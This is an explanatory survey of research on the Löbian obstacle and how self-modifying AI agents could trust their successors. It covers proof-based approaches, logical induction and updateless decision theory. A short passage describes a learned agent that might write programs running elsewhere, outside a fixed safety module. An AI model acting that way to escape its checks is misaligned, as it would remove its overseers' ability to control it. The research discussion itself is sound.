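Developers can also use evidence that a purely proof-based agent must ignore. If a child has produced a million proofs about the registers and every conclusion has turned out to be true, a person could reasonably expect the next one to be true as well, but the parent could not use those successes as a proof of line 3. The developers could also use set theory, a stronger system, to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, and approve the first child on that basis. If they gave the parent set theory to reason with, it would be unable to approve a child that also used set theory.

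## Logical systems that get around Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem prevents an agent from proving, in general, that whatever its own formal system proves is true. The agent may still be able to prove a weaker principle that is enough to approve a successor. Logicians have found several such principles, but each lacks something an agent might need.

### Herreshoff's descending sequence of theories

The chain PA+3, PA+2, PA+1, PA ends because each approval uses up a layer of trust. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft contains a sequence, due to Herreshoff, that never ends. Each member is a theory, meaning a formal system together with everything it proves.

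The construction needs a condition that holds for each number but has no general proof in Peano arithmetic. Let ψ(n) mean "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory". If set theory is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians think, ψ(n) is true for every n. Peano arithmetic proves ψ(0), ψ(1) and so on one at a time, because checking a single number is a finite calculation. But it cannot prove "for every n, ψ(n)", which means that set theory is consistent.

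The theory Tₙ consists of Peano arithmetic plus the following axiom for every statement φ, where □ₙ₊₁φ means "Tₙ₊₁ proves φ":

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ)

T₀ proves ψ(0), so it proves that if T₁ proves φ, then φ is true. A parent that uses T₀ can therefore complete the argument about the two registers for a child that uses T₁. The child can do the same for a grandchild that uses T₂, and so on indefinitely. Every theory in the sequence contains all of Peano arithmetic, so no agent uses a theory weaker than that.

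To see why the theories are consistent, suppose set theory were inconsistent and N were the first number to encode a contradiction. Then ψ(N) would be false, and the extra axioms of T_N would have no effect. T_N would be equivalent to PA, the theory before it to PA+1, and T₀ to PA+N, which is sound. Set theory can prove this, so it proves "if set theory is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent".

Suppose T₀ contained a contradiction. Set theory could then prove that T₀ is inconsistent, because the derivation can be checked within set theory. From this, set theory could prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency. So T₀ is consistent as long as set theory is.

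### A false theorem in every theory

The theories in the sequence are consistent, but they all prove that set theory is inconsistent. Let σ be the statement "some number encodes a contradiction in set theory", and let P be the statement "every theory in the sequence proves σ".

1. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves P.
2. Every Tₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so Tₙ proves P as well. In particular, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves σ.
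3. With its extra axiom for σ, Tₙ then proves "if ψ(n), then σ".
4. Tₙ also proves "if not ψ(n), then σ", because n would be a number of the kind σ describes.
5. So Tₙ proves σ in either case. This holds for every n, so P is true.

Peano arithmetic can carry out these five steps itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P". It therefore proves P by Löb's theorem, and since Peano arithmetic is sound, P is true.

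An agent in this sequence therefore reasons as though the chain of successors stopped at some number N. It can check that N is not 0, 1 or any other number it tries, but it still has a proof that N exists. This could affect its actions. Suppose the water company's program considers a plan to search for a contradiction in set theory and send crews to mend a burst pipe when the search ends. It can prove that the search will end, so it can prove that the plan will mend the pipe. If set theory is consistent, the search will never end and the crews will never mend the pipe.

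### Parametric polymorphism: safe for κ more steps

Fallenstein's alternative, "parametric polymorphism", lets every agent use the same system. It extends Peano arithmetic with a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. The name comes from programming, where one piece of code can work for many types of data, just as one proof here works for many values of κ.

For every statement φ(κ), the system has this axiom, in which □ means provability in the same enlarged system:

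κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

So if κ is above zero, anything the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

Suppose two valves must never be open at the same time. An agent may take an action only after proving that it is safe for κ steps, meaning that the valves will not both be open during that time. A parent agent is deciding whether to build a child with the same logical system and the same rule. The handover takes one step, during which both valves stay shut, and the child will leave them shut permanently if it finds no proof. The difficult case is when the child finds a proof and acts.

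| Stage of the parent's argument | Steps left to cover | What the parent can prove |
|---|---|---|
| κ is 0 | 0 | Building the child is safe, because there are no steps to cover |
| κ is above 0, and the handover begins | κ | The valves stay shut for one step |
| The child takes over | κ − 1 | The child has a proof that its action is safe for κ steps |
| The parent applies the axiom | κ − 1 | The child's action is safe for κ − 1 steps |
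| The parent adds the handover | 0 | Building the child is safe for 1 + (κ − 1) = κ steps |

The parent can rely on the child's proof for only κ − 1 steps, but the handover has already covered the remaining step. The child can use the same argument for its own successor, starting again from κ, so the count does not shrink with each generation.

The system is also sound, whichever whole number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so all the theorems are true for 0. If κ is 1, the axioms say only that the theorems are true for 0, as just shown. The same reasoning then covers 2, 3 and every later number. Unlike Herreshoff's theories, this system has no false theorem about set theory.

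For a statement that doesn't mention κ, such as "3 × 4 = 8", the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and the statement is provable, the statement is true". If the system could prove κ > 0, it could prove of each such statement that it is true if provable, which Löb's theorem rules out for a consistent system. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove that κ is at least 1.

Critics of this approach object that the agent never concludes that the valves will be safe for all time. An outside mathematician can draw that conclusion because the theorem "this action is safe for κ steps" is true for every value of κ, which rules out both valves opening at any later step. But the agent cannot derive "for every number n, the action is safe for n steps" from its theorem about κ. A general rule allowing this would again give the system full trust in its own proofs.

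The agent's actions are safe for any number of steps, so the objection does not show that it will open both valves at step κ + 1. The objection is to the agent's reasons. Its designers want permanent safety, but the agent looks for proofs of a statement that, as far as it can tell, might cover no steps at all. If it had to decide whether to keep or replace this rule, it could not use the designers' argument for it.

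### A task that agents put off forever

In *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares explain how trusting a successor can go wrong even without a mistake about set theory. An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. It can press the button now, or leave its code unchanged and decide at the next step. It reasons that its future self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either would meet its goal, so it waits. Its future self reasons the same way and waits too, and nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

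An agent that uses ordinary set theory would press the button at once, because it cannot prove that relying on its future self is good enough. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way set theory solves the paradox.

Herreshoff's sequence does not avoid the paradox. Its axioms cover every statement, including "the button is pressed at some time", so each agent can prove that leaving the button for the next agent to press is acceptable. An agent with Fallenstein's κ avoids the paradox, but it can also refuse reasonable delays. If it has to prove "the button is pressed within κ steps", it cannot put off pressing the button until tomorrow, because κ might be 0.

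### Trusting only statements that a calculation could refute

In Fallenstein and Soares's model, each action includes an outside effect, such as moving a robot's arm, and the state the agent leaves itself in. The model also includes a probability that the boundary between agent and environment will break down, so that the successor no longer simply receives an observation and carries out its chosen action.

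The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. It accepts a suggestion only if the component proves that the suggested action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The component can be clever but unreliable, because a separate routine checks its proofs.

To approve a successor of the same kind, the agent has to know that the successor's fallback is good enough and that the successor's proofs lead to true conclusions. For the second condition, Fallenstein and Soares use a sequence of theories that Fallenstein described in 2013. Each theory proves that the next one's theorems are true only for theorems of the form "for every number l, C(l)", where a finite calculation can check C(l) for any given l. Their example is "up to time l, the AI does not destroy the world". The goal for the two valves also has this form, because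 a record of the steps so far would show whether the valves had ever been open together.

"The button is pressed at some time" does not have this form. No finite record can refute it, because someone could still press the button later. The sequence thus excludes the statement that led to endless delay. Its theories are all sound, and an agent can approve an unlimited number of rewrites.

Comparing two plans over an unlimited future seems to require an infinite sum. Fallenstein and Soares avoid this by discounting later utility. They replace the comparison with the equivalent statement that, for all times T and T′, the new plan's utility up to T plus the most it could still gain afterwards is at least the fallback's utility up to T′.

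For example, suppose utility is at most 1 per step and counts half as much at each step as at the one before. After step 10, the remaining steps together can add only about 0.001. If the new plan were worse than the fallback by 0.01 in total, a comparison up to step 10 would reveal it. The method covers more than yes-or-no safety goals, but it needs utilities and discounts that a computer can calculate exactly, which real environments may not permit.

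The Gödel machine has an additional problem, because it must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing to search. It cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. An inconsistent system could prove anything, so a machine that continued to search might accept any rewrite its searcher proposed, and by luck that could be the best one possible. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any particular rewrite is better than continuing to search.

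### Reflection in a proof assistant

Proof assistants, such as Lean, are programs that check proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, programmed a limited form of trust into one called HOL4. Outer HOL is the higher-order logic in which HOL4 works, and inner HOL is a formal description of the same logic inside it. They aimed to prove in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true.

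Kumar and other colleagues had already proved that every theorem of inner HOL is true in every model of it, where a model is a mathematical structure in which the axioms hold. Fallenstein and Kumar then wrote about 1,800 lines of code that constructs a model for a given statement. In that model, the inner copy of the statement is true exactly when the original is true in outer HOL. If inner HOL proves the copy, then the copy is true in the model, so the original is true.

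The construction does not conflict with Löb's theorem because outer HOL needs an assumption that inner HOL lacks, namely that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable size too large to reach by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by joining a smaller number of smaller sets. A collection of this size can serve as the model's universe of sets.

The assumption gives only one round of trust, and a program that updates itself repeatedly needs more. Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that may install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. Developers need to verify the updating mechanism only once if every version has to keep it, but if a new version may change it, each version must be able to rely on proofs about the next.

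For this, Fallenstein and Kumar implemented model polymorphism. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, will behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that there are t distinct inaccessible cardinals, the smallest of which is large enough to contain HOL's basic objects. The operating system installs version v only if it has a proof that, for every t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v). Outer HOL can then conclude that C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).

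So relying on a proof takes one more cardinal than the proof assumes. But each update also leaves one fewer update to cover. The table shows the argument for three updates.

| Version | Updates left to cover | Cardinals its own safety proof assumes | Cardinals the previous version needs to rely on that proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 3 | No previous version |
| After one update | 2 | 2 | 3 |
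| After two updates | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| After three updates | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The previous version always has exactly as many cardinals as it needs. Every version must meet the same requirement, which covers all values of t, so the system needs no maximum number of updates.

Concluding that the system is safe for any number of updates requires assuming C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, a still stronger assumption, supplies a model in which this holds. The developers could accept that assumption, but HOL alone cannot prove it. The agent therefore still cannot conclude that the system is "safe for all time", because it cannot prove that enough cardinals exist.

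The proof assistant Milawa uses a different rule. It can replace its whole proof checker if given a proof that the new one accepts only statements the old one could have proved. This avoids any claim about truth, but the new checker cannot prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could support a version of HOL that accepts more powerful checkers if someone proves them sound.

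MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the work was partly meant to find engineering problems that the theory had not revealed. The most important problem arose because HOL uses single definitions for many types of object. By 2015, Fallenstein and Kumar had demonstrated the method of proof but not an agent that used it to modify itself. They next planned to build toy agents that reasoned by model polymorphism.

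### Assistants that think but do not act

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver describes a machine that builds an assistant only to prove theorems, not to act. The machine is allowed to open a valve once it has verified statement A, and the assistant, which uses the same formal system, reports that it has found a proof of A. The machine can then conclude that A is provable, but to conclude that A is true it must check the whole proof itself, which it can't do if the proof is astronomically long.

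Letting the machine act on "A is provable" as well as on A would not help if it had proved only that A is either true or provable, without proving which. Weaver's solution adds the concept of an assertible statement, one that has a perfect rational justification. The axioms permit the step from A to "A is assertible", but not from "A is assertible" to A. They also let the system prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Under a new rule, if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". The machine can then infer "A is assertible" from the assistant's report and open the valve.

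Inferring that a statement is true because it is assertible would cause a contradiction. Let L be the sentence "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible, because every true statement is, and this contradicts L. So L is false. If every assertible statement were true, then L, being false, would not be assertible. But then L would be true as well as false. Weaver also has to give up the assumption that a statement about assertibility must be either true or false.

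Weaver proves that if the original system is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false arithmetical statement is assertible. In arithmetic, then, giving up the step back does not make the rule for actions unsafe, even though the machine now acts on statements that it cannot infer to be true.

The same approach works for a problem posed by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who asked whether a system could be designed so that, if it proves "A(n) is provable for every n", it also proves "A(n) is true for every n". Weaver shows that this is impossible for any consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic and has axioms a computer can list. Let A(n) mean "n does not encode a contradiction in this system". If A(n) is true for a given n, a finite calculation proves it. If A(n) is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). The system can therefore prove that A(n)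 is provable for every n, and the proposed property would let it prove its own consistency. With Weaver's axioms, the machine can conclude only that the general statement is assertible, but this is enough for it to act.

A self-modifying machine could apply Weaver's idea by rewriting its theorem prover while leaving the code that controls its actions unchanged. The prover could become far more capable and suggest plans that the original machine would never have found. But like the parent that checks every proof before acting, the original machine never hands over control.

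For agents that do act, Weaver proposes another method with unspecified numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, each greater than the next. The parent may act if it can prove that success is assertible κ₁ times, meaning "it is assertible that it is assertible that …". The child follows the same rule with κ₂. From the child's proof, the parent can conclude that it is assertible that success is assertible κ₂ times. That makes κ₂ + 1 times, which is κ₁, so the parent may build the child. The parent must also know that the child will do something, for example because the child has a slow method to fall back on.

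No ordinary whole number can decrease by one forever without going below zero. The method is consistent because every proof uses only finitely many of the κs, but Weaver admits it is "nonstandard". He thinks an ordinary solution is unlikely unless someone changes the problem.

### Löb-safe logics

A different response is to change the rules for knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the standard logics for these concepts become inconsistent when agents can reason about self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem then applies to belief as it does to proof. If the logic assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent, the theorem implies that the agent believes a contradiction.

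Ahrenbach gets around the theorem by giving up positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes something also believes that it believes it. This principle corresponds to the third fact used in the proof of Löb's theorem, "if φ is provable, it is provable that φ is provable". Without it, the proof stops at step 5. Ahrenbach keeps the principles that whatever an agent knows is true and that its beliefs are consistent. He replaces positive introspection with the weaker condition that an agent believes something only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows it.

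But this does not remove every paradox. Let R be the sentence "the agent does not know R". If the agent knew R, R would be true, and so the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know R. This is R itself, so we have proved R. Ahrenbach's logic includes the rule that agents know everything provable in the logic, so the agent does know R. This contradiction is a version of the paradox of the knower, and deriving it does not require positive introspection. The logic is consistent only if it excludes sentences such as R, though Ahrenbach criticises the standard logics for needing the same exclusion.

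The approach also has limited use for proof-based agents. A designer can choose whether an imaginary agent notices its own beliefs, but Peano arithmetic can check its own proofs whatever the designer chooses. Ahrenbach's model covers what agents know and believe but includes no parent agent that has to approve a child, so a designer would still have to work out how such an agent could hand over control.

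### How the repairs meet the four requirements

The table compares the repairs with the four requirements from the 2013 draft.

| Repair | Minimum level of trust | Exact actions unnecessary | Approval of similar agents | Successor as part of the world | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's sequence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | True theorems: every theory proves that set theory is inconsistent |
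| Fallenstein's κ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A proof by the agent that it is safe for all time |
| Sound theories in Fallenstein and Soares | Yes | Yes | Yes, for goals whose failure a finite calculation would reveal | Yes | Trust in other kinds of statement |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's model polymorphism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as software | Reliance on standard axioms alone: it assumes large cardinals |
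| Weaver's assistant | Yes | Yes, because the assistant takes none | No, because the assistant cannot act | Yes | Handing over control |
| Weaver's sequence of κs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary whole numbers as values of the κs |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled | Not modelled | Positive introspection |

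## Trust based on probability instead of proof

Researchers disagree about whether a self-improving agent needs proofs. In an online exchange with Fallenstein in 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, pointed out that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving that their reasoning is sound. He had seen no argument for why an AI should be different. Program analysts also routinely prove facts about software, although Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs.

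Steinhardt thought an AI could do the same by choosing changes that are easy to check. It could sort the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and draw an arrow between two groups wherever the new program might cause that move. The diagram would include every move that could happen, though it may also include some that never do. So if no path leads to a group where something has gone wrong, the change is safe. More generally, the AI could require a safety proof for every proposed change.

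Fallenstein replied that work on the Löbian obstacle starts from that rule. People who judge the rule safe are trusting the proofs, and the AI cannot trust its successor's proofs in the same way. Steinhardt's diagram avoids the problem when the AI can work out in some detail what the new program does. Fallenstein was thinking of the millionth AI in a chain, designed by its predecessor on principles that nobody understood when the chain began. The first AI can approve that chain only for general reasons, such as each AI building only safe successors.

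### How safe each of a billion changes would have to be

Fallenstein's main argument for proofs is quantitative and appears in MIRI's interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). If N changes carry independent risks, a 99 per cent chance that the AI's goals survive them all requires a risk of no more than about 0.01/N for each. The last column of the table uses the 3/n bound for n tests without a failure to give the number of tests needed to establish such a low risk for a single change at 95 per cent confidence.

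| Number of changes | Highest acceptable risk per change | Tests needed for each change |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

Even 300 billion tests would help only if they resembled the later uses, and Fallenstein thinks they could not. Developers want to know whether an early rewrite will still have the intended results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system, and they cannot simulate that without already having resources on that scale.

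The acceptable risk per change depends heavily on the number of changes. One critic asked why an AI would need billions of changes when people manage without them. If 100 large changes were enough, a risk of 1 in 10,000 for each would be acceptable, and ordinary engineering sometimes achieves that.

Fallenstein also calls a risk of one in 100 billion sufficient but not necessary. If an AI accepted a risk of 0.5 per cent on its first change and halved the risk with each later change, the total risk would never exceed 1 per cent. Steinhardt suggested a more flexible tool from probability theory, the martingale, which is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Suppose developers could define a danger score that is never negative, starts at 0.01 and reaches 1 if the AI's goals fail. If no change raises the score on average, then by a standard theorem the chance of failure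 is at most 1 per cent over any number of changes, even if the score rises and falls.

This is possible because failures can be correlated. Suppose one program checks every change, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the program is faulty. A faulty checker might approve a thousand bad changes, but if a working one approves none, the chance of any failure is still only 1 per cent. Proofs from shared axioms have the same advantage.

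Fallenstein accepted that martingales allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances, but thought the AI would still need extreme confidence on most steps. Someone also has to show, without being able to simulate the results, that a change does not raise the danger score on average. The only way Fallenstein knew to reach such confidence by abstract reasoning was to have a computer check formal proofs.

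The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objected that formal verification scales badly, partly because people have to write a correct specification first. Fallenstein expected future AIs to be better at verification, especially if their designers gave them "intuitions" about code that translate easily into proofs. Such an AI would prove how its program behaves on ideal hardware, then use probability and error correction to deal with the real machine. It would not use logic to reason about physical objects such as chairs. But the developers could still have specified the wrong property, and the chance of that is probably far higher than one in 100 billion.

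In the exchange with Steinhardt, Fallenstein imagined a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain trying to become superintelligent through billions of small edits while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected it either to fail or to stop long before the billionth edit, unless it used formal proofs. Steinhardt agreed, with some hedging, that their main disagreement was whether some way of reasoning closer to a person's than to a logician's could be safe enough.

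Paul Christiano, another participant, thought an agent could rely on justified beliefs of any kind, not only proofs, but that nobody had a formal account of how an agent could reason that its decisions are good because its beliefs match reality. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, doubted that the Löbian obstacle is important but thought people could legitimately disagree, partly because nobody knows what future reliable reasoners will look like, and they might face some of the same difficulties as formal proof.

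### A top level that never changes

Another objection is that an AI may not have to approve changes to every part of itself. Developers could keep the top level of the system, such as the learning algorithm, unchanged and let everything below it improve. The top level would never have to trust a replacement for itself, so the AI would not need full self-trust. In Amin's tower of interpreters, the Lean kernel is the unchanged top level.

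How far the rest of the AI can improve depends on what the fixed part can judge. One critic imagined a robot arm that bakes cakes in a box, next to a button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any action with a non-negligible chance of pressing the button, and it must also approve any edit to the AI's code. The critic asked whether the module would really reject a faster sorting routine. A respondent expected the system to be safe but unable to improve itself effectively, because its designers had not designed the module to judge self-modification. A proof that two sorting routines always give the same output is easy to check, but a new planning routine is supposed to give different outputs, and the module would have to judge all of them.

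Abram Demski, who works on conditions under which agents preserve their properties, replied to a version of this objection that a fixed learning algorithm could still produce an agent with its own preferences about self-improvement, and that developers cannot rule this out if they do not understand what the algorithm will learn. Such an agent could also write a separate program, without the fixed top level, to run on another computer. The restriction would therefore have to cover everything the system builds, including programs that run elsewhere.

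### Probabilities for statements about themselves

An agent that relies on probabilities instead of proofs can still run into paradoxes of self-reference. Suppose an agent knows exactly what probability it assigns to every sentence, and let H be the sentence "the agent assigns H a probability below 0.3". No exact probability for H is then consistent with what the agent knows. If it assigns less than 0.3, it knows H is true and should assign 1. If it assigns 0.3 or more, it knows H is false and should assign 0.

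H is a relative of the liar sentence, "this sentence is false". In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski used the liar sentence to show that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. According to *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"*, one response is to build a tower of languages, each defining truth for those below it. Another is to call some sentences "undefined", but this also leaves many ordinary sentences of interest undefined. Probabilities can preserve more information about such sentences.

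Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found what MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They replaced truth with probability and required the system to know its own probabilities only approximately. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The system can now give H a probability of 0.3. It has to be certain that the probability of H lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for any narrower range around 0.3. But it may remain unsure whether the value is slightly below 0.3. If it assigns a 30 per cent chance to the value being below 0.3, then it gives H a probability of 0.3, as required.

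The four authors used a fixed-point theorem to prove that a complete assignment of this kind exists, but their proof gives no method for calculating the probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* warns that the Löbian obstacle remains, because researchers would still need a computable version and a demonstration with a self-modifying agent.

### Where the proof of Löb's theorem breaks down

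By Löb's theorem, a formal system that proves "if φ is provable, then φ" already proves φ. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong examined whether this holds when "φ has a high probability" replaces "φ is provable". He found that the usual proof fails for a system with approximate self-knowledge.

The usual proof relies on the fact that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. The probabilistic version loses a little precision. If φ has a probability of at least 0.9, the system can be nearly certain only that the probability is at least some value just under 0.9, such as 0.8999. Let L be a sentence equivalent to "if L has a probability of at least 0.9, then φ". Following the old steps, the system can prove only "if L has a probability of at least 0.9001, then φ". This is slightly weaker than L, so the system cannot conclude L and cannot go on to derive φ. The gap can be made as small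 as we like, but any gap above zero blocks the proof.

A failed proof leaves open whether the theorem is true for some other reason. Armstrong therefore gave a counterexample in which φ is a contradiction, ⊥:

1. The system proves that ⊥ is false, and it also proves that the probability of "not ⊥" is above 0.99.
2. It knows that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, so it proves that P(⊥) is below 0.01.
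3. It therefore proves that "P(⊥) is at least 0.9" is false.
4. A conditional with a false condition is true, so it proves "if P(⊥) is at least 0.9, then ⊥".

If Löb's theorem held for probabilities, the system could prove a contradiction (⊥), so the probabilistic version of the theorem fails for any consistent system that meets these conditions. Such a system can rule out that it gives a contradiction a high probability, whereas no consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove that it will never prove a contradiction.

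Changing the notation is not enough to avoid Löb's theorem. *Logic in the Language of Probability* shows that one can rewrite classical logic with "has probability 1" in place of "is provable" without changing its meaning. The theorem would still hold in the rewritten system, but it fails when a system lacks exact knowledge of itself.

Armstrong's result removes an obstacle, but it does not provide an agent that trusts its successor. He acknowledged that copies of an agent could trust each other this way only if someone found probabilities that were both well defined and computable. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit him with the observation in *Understanding Trust* (2025), but note that he did not prove a tiling result, which would show that agents preserve their properties over time.

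### Logical induction: a market in mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises these probabilities over time. It can assign probabilities to the possible outputs of a long calculation before the calculation ends.

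The algorithm works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's current probability. A theorem prover runs in the background and settles more statements as the days pass. The traders are programs that read the prices and decide what to buy and sell. Each trader's running time can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

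A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum. A logical inductor is a series of prices that no such trader can exploit. To find such prices, the algorithm combines the traders into one and looks each day for prices at which the combined trader could make almost no profit, whichever statements turn out to be true.

Suppose the market keeps pricing statements of the form "the nth digit of π is 7" at $0.30. A trader could sell a few shares in these statements at a time and wait for the theorem prover to calculate the digits. If about one digit in ten is a 7, each sale brings in $0.30 and costs about $0.10 on average, so the trader's profits keep growing. The market must therefore stop overpricing these statements. If no fast program can find a pattern in the digits, the prices will settle near $0.10 for digits that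 nobody has calculated yet.

*Understanding Trust* compares this with the Dutch book argument for the ordinary laws of probability. In that argument, a bookmaker who knows only what the bettor knows, and everything that follows from it, can make a guaranteed profit if the bettor's probabilities break the laws. But a real reasoner has not drawn every conclusion, and some are much harder to draw than others. A logical inductor therefore only has to avoid losses that a trader could find with limited computation.

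Critch (2016), in the abstract of a talk on the method, describes the algorithm as learning to "trust itself", because it gives a high probability to its own predictions being accurate. In symbols, let Pₙ(φ) be the price of φ on day n, and let f(n) be some later day, such as 2n. Let S be the statement "on day f(n), the price of φₙ will be above p". For any series of statements φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write down quickly:

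Pₙ(φₙ and S) ≳ p × Pₙ(S)

The sign ≳ means that the left side may be less than the right, but only by an amount that shrinks to zero as n increases. If the price of S is not close to zero, we can divide by Pₙ(S). The present probability of φₙ, given that the later price will be above p, is then at least about p.

A trade shows why. Let p be 0.9, and suppose the market charges $0.50 for S and $0.30 for "φ and S". The market then gives φ a probability of only 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, conditional on its own later price for φ being above 0.9. A trader can buy one share of "φ and S" for $0.30 and sell 0.9 of a share of S for $0.45, which leaves the trader with $0.15.

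| Later price of φ | What the trader owes on S | What the share of "φ and S" is worth | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or below | $0 | $0 | $0.15 |
| Above 0.9 | $0.90 | More than $0.90 | More than $0.15 |

The trader gains either way and could exploit the market by repeating the trade, so a logical inductor has to stop setting such prices. The exact theorem replaces the sharp threshold at p with a gradual one, because a sentence like H, whose price stays close to its own threshold, would otherwise cause problems.

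The theorem resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle, but it covers mathematics and logic, which Spohn left out of his version. The market can rely on its later price before that price is known, so the theorem fits Vinge's principle.

The theorem holds only in the long run, which is a weakness for a seed AI. Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and that it may make a given kind of mistake any finite number of times. The theorem doesn't specify a day after which the errors are small. A logical inductor could misjudge each of its first billion self-modifications and still satisfy the theorem, whereas Fallenstein's calculation required near certainty from the start. The theorem also covers only the later beliefs of the same algorithm after it has run for longer, and a successor with a new design might not be a logical inductor.

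Christiano later worked with colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, on heuristic estimators. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical quantity and some informal arguments about it, and return a best guess of its value. Suppose two wires in a circuit each carry a 1 on half of all inputs. Without other information, the estimator might treat them as independent and guess that both carry a 1 on a quarter of inputs. Given an argument that the wires always agree, it should raise the guess to a half. The researchers proposed that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, which is close to the self-trust of a logical inductor. Such an estimator could in principle bound the risk of a particular successor without a full proof, but it remains a set of desired properties rather than a general algorithm.

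### Choosing as one would have wanted to in advance

An agent's beliefs about its later beliefs are only part of the problem, because a successor also acts. *Understanding Trust* examines whether an agent that maximises expected utility would want to change its own later decisions. Under the paper's definition, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self, given the opportunity. The definition also covers people deciding whether to trust an AI, a case that Demski and colleagues think may be even more important.

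Most decision theories fail this test in some situations. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay expects to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying only loses $10. An agent that judges by its latest information would refuse at that point, so before the toss it would want to modify itself into an agent that pays.

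Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009 to remove such conflicts. A UDT agent makes the choice it would have wanted to commit to before it learned which situation it was in. It therefore pays the $10. Dai produced two versions, in which E is the expected utility by the agent's original beliefs, o is an observation, a is an action and π* is the agent's policy:

- UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time and picks the action a with the highest E(utility | π*(o) = a).
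- UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy π with the highest E(utility | π* = π).

Dai developed UDT 1.1 because an agent using UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, is told that this is its second turn and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If an agent using UDT 1.0 assigns probability q to pressing green on the other turn, green is worth $10q and red is worth $5(1 − q). It will press red whenever q is below one third, so it may end up with $5. An agent using UDT 1.1 compares complete policies for both turns and presses green twice.

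### When an agent has no reason to change itself

In the model of Demski and colleagues, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond to certain observations in a particular way. Each such action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot that can alter its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to. An agent's effective policy is the policy that produces the same outward behaviour without any self-modification.

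Every theorem also assumes fairness, since no agent could be expected to leave itself unmodified if its environment penalised it for doing so. For UDT 1.1, fairness means that two policies with the same outward behaviour must have the same expected utility. A fair environment could penalise an agent for walking east, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python.

With that assumption, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification, because any such policy has an effective policy with the same outward behaviour, and by fairness the two are equally good. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 settles every future choice in one enormous calculation. The agent never relies on a decision it has yet to work out, so the theorem does not explain how it could trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict.

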